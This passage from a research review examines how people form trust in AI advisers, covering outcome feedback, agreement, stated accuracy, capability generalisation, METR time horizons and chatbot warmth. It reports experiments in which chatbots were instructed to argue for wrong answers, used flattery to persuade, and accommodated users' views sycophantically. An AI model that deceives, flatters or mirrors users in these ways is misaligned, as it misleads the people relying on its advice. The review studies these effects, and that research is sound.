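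Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, in which about 90% of participants followed the adviser even without feedback, leaving little room for a good record to raise trust. Experiment 3 fits less well, because 67% followed an adviser whose good record they could see, but only 38% followed one with an equally good record they could not see. Feedback therefore seems able to raise trust as well as lower it when the advice is hard to accept. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) similarly reports that feedback on outcomes increased the weight people gave to an AI's predictions, and did so more reliably than explanations of how the AI worked.

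### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Even without feedback, people can compare an adviser's opinions with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Each person met four advisers about a hundred times apiece. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. The more accurate advisers still had more influence on participants who received no feedback on individual trials.

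Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people treat agreement with their own confident answers as evidence that an adviser is good. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, they can put the adviser's chance of being right at 20%, but if they are only guessing, they learn nothing from the disagreement.

How much agreement reveals depends on how good the person is at the task. Suppose that on two-option questions a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

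agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. It takes many questions to notice that difference. A person who is right only half the time will agree with an adviser half the time, however accurate the adviser is.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports two tasks in which participants chose between two advisers, one more accurate than the other. In a dot task, participants were right 71% of the time on their own. After 60 trials with each adviser and no feedback, they chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. In a task about the dates of historical events, participants were right 59% of the time on their own and had 15 trials with each adviser. They showed no preference for the more accurate adviser without feedback,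 but chose it 67% of the time with feedback.

Participants in the experiments of Jones and colleagues got about half of the questions right, so they could learn almost nothing about an adviser from how often it agreed with them. Weighting agreement by confidence would not have helped, because an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two. Without feedback, participants could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments. Experiment 2 is therefore good evidence that people could not identify a bad adviser from how it argued, but weaker evidence about subjects people know well, where their confident answers are usually right. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have prevented participants from learning about advisers through agreement.

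*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowledge does help. Participants earned money for right answers to ten quiz questions while a human or an AI tried to persuade them of either a right or a wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, became less persuasive by about one percentage point per question, mainly because participants increasingly resisted its wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop with human persuaders, which counts against the explanation that people who resist once are simply harder to persuade. The experiment did not vary feedback, so it cannot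 show how much participants would have learned entirely on their own.

Agreement misleads people when they and the adviser make the same mistakes. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments without feedback, participants chose the more agreeable adviser about 61% of the time in the dot task and 63% in the dates task. When choosing between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they split about evenly. With feedback, they chose the accurate one 83% of the time.

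A chatbot can also come to agree with its user by adapting to them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes conversations about how much of £97 to give to charity. When asked directly, the AI gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested, because it accommodated the participants' views. A user who takes such agreement as independent confirmation will trust the chatbot too much.

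### Cue validity and the effect of conversation

A record might affect how much people rely on an adviser without their trusting it. They may learn only how well its advice predicts the right answer, which psychologists call cue validity, and they could learn this as easily about a coloured light as about a chatbot. On a two-option question, advice that is always right is a perfect cue. Advice that is always wrong is just as useful, since the person can pick the other option, but advice that is right half the time is worthless.

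Jones and colleagues tested this idea with the one-line hints in Experiment 3. A hint has no argument or rapport, so if records work mainly through argument or rapport, they should matter much less for hints. With feedback, however, a good record raised the odds of persuasion about fivefold for hints and about eightfold for conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues consider this consistent with a simple account in which people learn how good a cue the advice is, and conversation makes any advice more persuasive. The test was not very sensitive, since each group had only about 50 people. When the researchers measured changes in confidence instead, the record made about twice as much difference for conversations as for hints, a result that was barely statistically significant.

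People can overlook a chatbot's poor record during a conversation because a new argument gives them a reason to accept its answer. After four confirmed failures, 21% of participants still let the chatbot talk them out of a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of, while only 6% abandoned such an answer because of a hint. Conversation may also make a bad answer look better. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people learned without feedback which advisers were good at dating historical events. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, but a chatbot arguing for one of two plausible options rarely makes such an obvious error, and it can invent an explanation if someone objects.

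But conversation also helped people notice errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Correct hints had no such advantage over incorrect ones. Across all four experiments, the advantage was smaller when people were less confident to begin with, and people often consult chatbots because they are unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when people were initially 90% confident, but only about one point more when they were 50% confident.

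Participants who resisted a false argument did not become more sceptical of the chatbot that made it. In Experiment 2, they rated the adviser that was never right as being wrong more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), yet they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

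They also used another AI model to label 3,563 conversations, looking for what made each one persuasive. Flattery was the strategy most consistently associated with success. When the chatbot's first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The study did not randomly assign flattery, so it may partly have been a response to people who already seemed receptive. Flattery is also not necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

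Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more, a trait called need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although they had answered more questions correctly on their own.

### AI and human advisers with equal records

Experiment 4 gave human and AI advisers the same records, and a good record made much more difference for the AI. On the fifth question, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

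One possible explanation is that people expect software to behave consistently, so they rely more on its past behavior to predict its future behavior. Another is that the human advisers were often right for bad reasons. The researchers assigned them answers to defend, regardless of what they knew about the subject. When the assigned answer was true, 35% of the human advisers' conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the AI's. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback that such advisers had been right may not have made them much more credible. Participants thought the always-right human and AI advisers had made errors about equally often, but rated the AI more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

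The second explanation has some further support. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These participants were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly thought their adviser was human. The advisers' writing therefore probably mattered more than whether participants thought it came from a human or an AI. An AI paired with a human expert might not have had the same advantage.

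The results only partly resemble algorithm aversion. Errors seemed to reduce the AI's persuasiveness more than the humans'. In the groups whose adviser was right half the time, persuasion by the AI fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while persuasion by humans fell from 50% to 45%. But the AI remained more persuasive. By contrast, people who had watched Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model make mistakes tended to choose a human instead, though that model did not argue for its forecasts.

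### Telling error from intent to mislead

Participants who noticed that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. After Experiment 1, those with the never-right adviser rated how likely it was that it had made errors or had incorrect information (5.7 out of 7 on average) and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer (5.9). Someone had given it that instruction, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice.

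The ratings do not quite show that, because both explanations can be true. An adviser defending a wrong answer will usually say incorrect things, so participants could reasonably rate both highly. Still, they had little basis for telling the two apart, and the difference affects what they should do next. An ignorant adviser may be worth consulting on another subject, but one working against the user is most dangerous on the subjects it knows best, because it can make the wrong answer convincing. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the same run of wrong answers could indicate a lack of ability or a lack of benevolence, and feedback on the answers alone is not enough to tell which.

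### How far the results apply

The evidence that people do not learn without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. The students earned nothing for being right, and people with more at stake might check the arguments more carefully. They also had only four conversations, whereas Pescetelli and Yeung's participants encountered each adviser about a hundred times. Persuasion showed no trend over the conversations in Experiment 2, but that is little evidence about someone who uses the same chatbot for a year.

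OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and a poor record may be harder to notice in newer models. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position when participants challenged it, which exposed the error. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. But both models were following instructions to persuade. An ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes by accident and may express doubt or correct itself when questioned, which would make its errors easier to spot. But it is right much of the time, which would make a pattern of errors harder to see.

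### Which everyday uses provide feedback

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorts a sample of conversations by type of use. The share of each type does not directly measure feedback, but users are likely to discover mistakes sooner in some types than in others.

| Use | Share of Australian conversations | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | Immediate on style, but little on whether the facts are right |
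| Seeking information | 20% | Usually only if the user checks another source |
| Self-expression | 17% | Often none, because there is no right answer |
| Practical guidance | 15% | Often slow, and hard to trace to the advice |
| Technical help | 9% | Often immediate, because a program runs or fails, though some faults stay hidden |

Practical guidance makes up a larger share worldwide, at about 29%. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, between 55% and 64% of the conversations studied in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) were personal, and health and wellness was a leading subject in all four countries. Feedback on health advice can be misleading as well as slow. Most colds clear up whatever a chatbot recommends, so a useless remedy may look like a success. Good career advice may look like a failure, because even a good application can be rejected.

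The tenant will get clear feedback if the housing office rejects her claim as late, but by then she will have lost the deposit. Until then, she may judge the chatbot by the tasks whose results she can see. If it has fixed her spreadsheet every time, she has a real record of success to go on, but only for spreadsheets.

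## Demonstrated capability and what people infer from it

A person who has never used an agent may still know something about what it can do. The maker of the tenant's chatbot advertises its score on a law exam, and might also publish a video of it drafting a letter to a landlord or state that it answers 92% of housing questions correctly. Demonstrated capability is what others have shown or stated that an agent can do, apart from the person's own history with it. The tenant builds up a record of the chatbot by seeing it succeed or fail at her own questions, whereas somebody else chose the exam questions, marked the answers and decided to publish the result.

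To use the exam score, the tenant has to infer that a chatbot with that score handles legal questions well, and that one that can answer exam questions will also get her deadline right. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. The maker may have trained the chatbot on old exam papers, in which case the score exaggerates its legal ability. Or the chatbot may handle contract law very well but have little information about the deposit rules in her city.

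### Stated and observed accuracy

The simplest sign of an AI model's ability is a number, such as its stated accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large experiments in which people made predictions with a model's help. They varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed when using it. Both affected trust, as measured by participants' ratings and by how often they changed a prediction to match the model's. The effect of stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy participants had observed.

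In the Beta model, a stated accuracy would set the starting totals. Suppose one person hears that a model is 90% accurate, another hears 60%, and each treats the figure as worth ten observations. The first starts at *a* = 9, *b* = 1 and the second at *a* = 6, *b* = 4. Both then see the model get 12 of 20 answers right, and they weigh successes and failures equally. Their trust is now 0.70 and 0.60, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10. If they weighed failures more heavily, the gap would close faster with a model that performed badly than with one that performed well, which is one way the effect of a stated figure could depend on experience.

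People don't always understand what a model's stated accuracy means. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes experiments in which people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a model's predictions. They followed the model less when its stated accuracy was lower, but they followed a model described as 50% accurate more than one with no stated accuracy, even though a coin toss would do as well when two answers are equally likely. Perhaps people take any figure as a sign that somebody has tested the model. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, so some participants had probably not thought about what it meant. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports a later experiment on detecting deception, in which giving people guidelines and an accuracy statement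 did not significantly increase their trust. Stating a model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably raise trust, and when it does, the increase may be unwarranted.

Large differences in observed accuracy have a clearer effect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, and varied how faithfully their explanations reflected the way they worked. It measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. Accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of the explanations did. Every version of a more accurate classifier ranked at least as high for trust as every version of a less accurate one.

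Few people choose between products that differ that much, and they may miss or discount smaller differences. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people used an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over several rounds. The change in accuracy had no significant effect on their trust. Regardless of how accuracy changed, participants who had to correct the system's detections trusted it less than those who only watched, perhaps because correcting an error makes it harder to overlook.

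### Displaying more functions

Companies often advertise an assistant by listing the things it can do. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a display makes people trust an assistant more. In the study, 270 Reddit users in the United States installed a browser extension and read a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an assistant's panel on the page. For about half, the panel gave a summary of the post. For the rest, it also included topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so everyone in the same condition saw the same thing.

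Of the participants who saw three functions, 96% said that the assistant had performed more than one, and on average they rated it as more versatile. But neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably raised ratings of the assistant's intelligence, ability, integrity or benevolence. The effect of the extra functions on perceived intelligence would have counted as significant on its own (*p* = 0.043), but not after the researchers corrected for the chance of false positives across twelve tests.

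In the same data, displaying more functions may have slightly raised the assistant's perceived ability, but there is no evidence of a large effect. Participants who thought the assistant more versatile also thought it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent rated its ability higher. The standardised links were 0.39 from display to perceived versatility, 0.60 from versatility to intelligence and 0.65 from intelligence to ability. If each link were causal, multiplying them would give an effect of the display on perceived ability of about 0.15. The experiment's direct estimate was 0.11, and its *p* value of 0.07 implies a margin of error from roughly −0.01 to 0.23, which includes both zero and 0.15.

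Participants already rated the assistant's ability at 5.4 out of 7 on average, which limited how much the rating could rise. They also met it only once and had nothing to lose by trusting it. Mao and colleagues measured what participants said about the assistant, not whether they would rely on it, for example by accepting its fact-check without looking anything up.

### Fluency, length and confidence

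When a person speaks fluently about a technical subject, that is some evidence of knowledge, because few people can talk at length about pension law without having studied it. A language model can write fluently about almost any subject, including ones on which it is wrong, so its fluency is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Length is also a poor guide, since a model can easily generate another three paragraphs of explanation.

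In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how far people misjudge the accuracy of language models' answers. Participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy and with their internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its own answer.

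Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers accompanied by the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so the ordinary explanations left out useful information about likely errors. Adjusting the explanations to match the models' confidence reduced the overestimation and narrowed the gap between participants and models in telling right answers from wrong ones.

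An assured tone is useful only if the agent is more often right when it sounds sure. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and sounds certain every time. Its tone doesn't help the user find the 20 errors. A second chatbot also gets 80 right but sounds doubtful about 30 answers, which include 15 of its errors. Its assured answers are right 65 times out of 70 and its doubtful ones 15 times out of 30, so the user knows which ones to check. The two chatbots are equally accurate, but someone comparing them for the first time could easily think the one that never hesitates is more capable.

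Most participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to interpret an AI's misplaced confidence, but they had feedback after every trial, which users often lack.

### The human generalization function

Someone who correctly judges that an agent did well on one task must still decide what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference. Their "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is how strongly a person believes that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x′*.

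To measure this, Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered another question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, in subjects that included law, business, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained an algorithm to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples in total.

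People's revisions followed consistent patterns, which a fairly small language model could learn to predict. For example, Vafa and colleagues suggest that people may expect a model that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Such expectations work well for people, because nearly everyone who has learned physics has also learned arithmetic. A language model, however, can lack an ability that almost anyone with its other abilities would have.

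That gap can make a stronger model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user works out that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, but concludes that the stronger one can do any mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the results would be as follows.

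| Questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Used, all right | Used, all right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not used | Used, all wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Not used | Used, all right |
| Right answers out of those used | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |

The stronger model does at least as well as the weaker one on every kind of question, but a third of the answers the user accepts from it are wrong. If a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the user gets 100 points from the weaker model and 200 − 100*c* from the stronger one. The stronger model is therefore worse for the user when *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

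Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is always possible when one model can do everything another can, as long as neither gets every question right or every question wrong. The proof does not show how common these reversals are, so they used their predictions of people's beliefs to estimate how various models would perform if people used them wherever they expected success. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones.

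If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, using a model makes sense only for questions it has more than a 90% chance of getting right. People rarely have that much confidence in a weak model, so they don't use it, but a few impressive answers from a strong model can make them confident enough to use it even on questions it will get wrong.

These estimates are based on what people believed after seeing a single answer. Nobody in the survey depended on a model for anything, and someone who uses an agent for months may discover its gaps, at least on tasks where they get feedback. Newer models have also closed many of GPT-4's gaps, but the argument applies to any agent whose abilities are uneven in ways its users do not expect.

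### Uneven capability at OpenAI

Agents in 2026 still have very uneven abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how well coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Someone who had watched an agent monitor training runs successfully for a week would have had little reason to expect such a low success rate at writing that code.

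Task length made less difference. In October, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a gap of 11 points. The gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points, though part of that could reflect length if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

Both figures for length had risen sharply since March, from 23% and 13%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned what the agents cannot do and stopped asking for it, which would exaggerate it. As in Vafa and colleagues' example, the success rate depends partly on which tasks people choose to delegate.

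What people infer also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counts tasks that an agent completed with some human steering as successes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A manager who hears only that agents can do a day's work may assume that they do it without help.

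### Why a capability figure is not a reliability figure

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of what agents can do, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent spends on it. Because of this, and because the model is predicted to fail half the time at that length, a horizon of eight hours doesn't show that a model can work unsupervised for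 a whole working day.

METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives these values.

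| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

A user who can tolerate one failure in five could give this model two-hour tasks, while a user who can tolerate only one in a hundred should limit it to five-minute tasks. The difference between these task lengths would be smaller with a larger *k*, but users cannot infer *k* from the horizon alone.

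METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher levels of success to grow at a similar rate to those it can measure. So reliability on a given task is probably improving, but nobody has good measurements at the level many users need.

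Horizons are also awkward to compare. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

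The tasks limit what anyone can infer from the horizon. They mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes newer tests that require more judgement. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were improving at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

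Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data on ordinary work, and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark horizons rely on converting scores from another index into METR's units, and because some of the tasks that employees gave to agents may have been impossible. Even if the first ratio were five times too high, the benchmark horizon would still be more than six times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's data.

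A user can learn more by trying the agent on the task in question, because a 50% success rate is usually an average over tasks with different chances of success. On tasks of roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes, the horizon METR reports for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, a user would estimate a 50% chance of success before trying any particular task. After one success, she would raise her estimate for the same task to 83%, because she could rule out that the model always fails at it. A success on a different task of the same length would be weaker evidence. How much weaker would depend on how similar the two tasks are for the model, which may differ from how similar they look to her.

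## Empathy and warmth

A user can judge an agent's manner from its first reply, before she has seen its track record or learned what it can do. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant it is sorry about her landlord before it gives her the legal deadline for her deposit. The sympathy has no bearing on what the deadline is, but it may affect whether she believes the chatbot's answer.

### Kinds of empathy, and what resembles it

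Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. People disagree about whether a machine could have either. Affective empathy is harder to attribute to a machine because it seems to require having feelings. Expressed empathy concerns only an agent's behaviour, so researchers can study its effects without settling that disagreement.

Warmth, human-likeness and benevolence often accompany expressed empathy, but each can occur without it.

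| Quality | How the tenant's chatbot might show it |
|---|---|
| Expressed cognitive empathy | "You sound worried about affording your next deposit." |
| Expressed affective empathy | "It makes me sad to hear this." |
| Warmth without empathy | "Great question! Happy to help!" |
| Human-likeness | A first name, a face and a voice |
| Benevolence without warmth | "The limit is 30 days. File today." |

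*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intent. This definition ties warmth to perceived rather than actual benevolence. For example, a chatbot that a landlords' association built to discourage claims could have the friendliest manner of any chatbot without any benevolence behind it.

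Few experiments isolate empathy. Some researchers make a chatbot warm by adding greetings, praise and emojis, which don't respond to the user's feelings. Others combine sympathetic phrases with informal language and reassurance. Findings about warmth may therefore not apply to a chatbot that correctly identifies why a user is upset.

### Why warmth might produce trust

People often respond to computers with habits they learned from dealing with other people. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, describe this line of research, known as "computers are social actors". For example, a compliment from a computer can please people much as one from a person would. Sun and Wang add that people give more weight to wording in text because it lacks the facial expressions and tone of voice they normally use to read each other.

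A friendly manner may also suggest good intent. According to the stereotype content model from social psychology, people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they intend to help or harm) and competence (whether they are able to). If people judge chatbots the same way, they will take a kind reply as evidence of good intent. Kindness is some evidence of good intent in a person, because hiding ill will takes effort, but a developer can make a chatbot friendly with a few lines of instructions, whatever its purpose.

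Finally, warmth may make using an agent feel less risky, which would give people less reason to check its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research in which people perceived less risk with warmer chatbots but were no more willing to accept them.

If warmth works by suggesting good intent, people should rate a warm agent as more trustworthy. If it works by lowering perceived risk, they should also check its answers less. Warmth could also reduce trust, because people who notice praise may suspect someone is trying to persuade them.

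### A warm chatbot in a quiz

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. For the mirror question, some participants saw the wrong answer, Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

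Participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants had about 2.1 times the odds of choosing its answer if it was warm rather than neutral (*p* = 0.030). Someone who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about two-thirds of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters most when a chatbot is wrong, because its answer then conflicts with other sources and leaves people unsure.

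The results give little support for that distinction. When the chatbot was right, warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.9. This is nearly the same effect, though it just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). A simpler explanation is that warmth made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Even this is tentative, because the effect across all questions was not significant (*p* = 0.077). Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions participants got right. Participants who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot could still choose one of two other wrong answers, so agreeing with it less would not always have improved their scores.

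Warmth also didn't detectably change how often people checked. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere. People differed so much that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect of warmth on checking, so it doesn't rule out that warmth lowers perceived risk.

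After the quiz, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of them held it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing, but people may also have left it out because it hardly affected them.

### A warm assistant and a flood barrier

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth in a decision with no right answer. 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

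They then talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied in two ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version included greetings, praise and emojis. It also either explained its points in general terms or tailored them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, for example by using analogies from that field. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

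| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

More than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whatever its style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The four groups' switching rates differed by no more than chance would produce.

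Confidence in the experts did depend on the assistant's style, and it fell most when the assistant was neutral and untailored. Warmth alone reduced the fall by 7.7 points after adjusting for differences between participants, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies fit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a formal one. They also suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant look less competent, and that analogies may have diluted its arguments. They did not test any of these explanations.

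Participants rated the warm assistants as warmer (5.4 out of 7) than the neutral ones (4.5), but did not report trusting the warm ones more, either emotionally or on the basis of perceived honesty and integrity. This counts against the idea that a friendly manner works by suggesting good intent, at least when the friendliness consists of praise and emojis.

### Why the two experiments differ

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Given the quiz experiment's margin of error, warmth could have multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by anything from 1.1 to 3.9. In the flood experiment, 57.0% of initial approvers switched after talking to a warm assistant and 57.1% after talking to a neutral one, which is compatible with warmth multiplying the odds of switching by anything from about 0.6 to 1.6. A multiplier of 1.3 would fit both experiments, although the two decisions are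 not strictly comparable. Warmth may therefore have a small effect that the quiz experiment overestimated by chance and the flood experiment was too small to detect.

If the difference is real, it probably has to do with the task. Yazan and colleagues point out that participants in the flood experiment had nothing to lose by making a poor decision about a fictional city, so they may not have felt the uncertainty that could make warmth matter. The quiz had correct answers and paid ten pence for each, though that is still a low stake.

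The assistant's role may matter more. The quiz chatbot appeared to be answering a question, whereas the flood assistant was arguing against a panel of experts. Praise from someone making a case can easily look like an attempt to persuade. Emojis may also have seemed more out of place because a public budget is a more formal subject than animals and mirrors.

Yazan and colleagues also suggest that warmth had little effect on trust in the flood experiment because the neutral assistants were already fairly warm. This could explain why neither experiment found a large effect, but it cannot explain why their results differ. The neutral chatbot in the quiz was just as warm, at 4.8 out of 7, and the gap between the warm and neutral versions was about 0.9 points in both experiments. Few companies sell a truly cold chatbot, but a comparison with one might find a larger effect.

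### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

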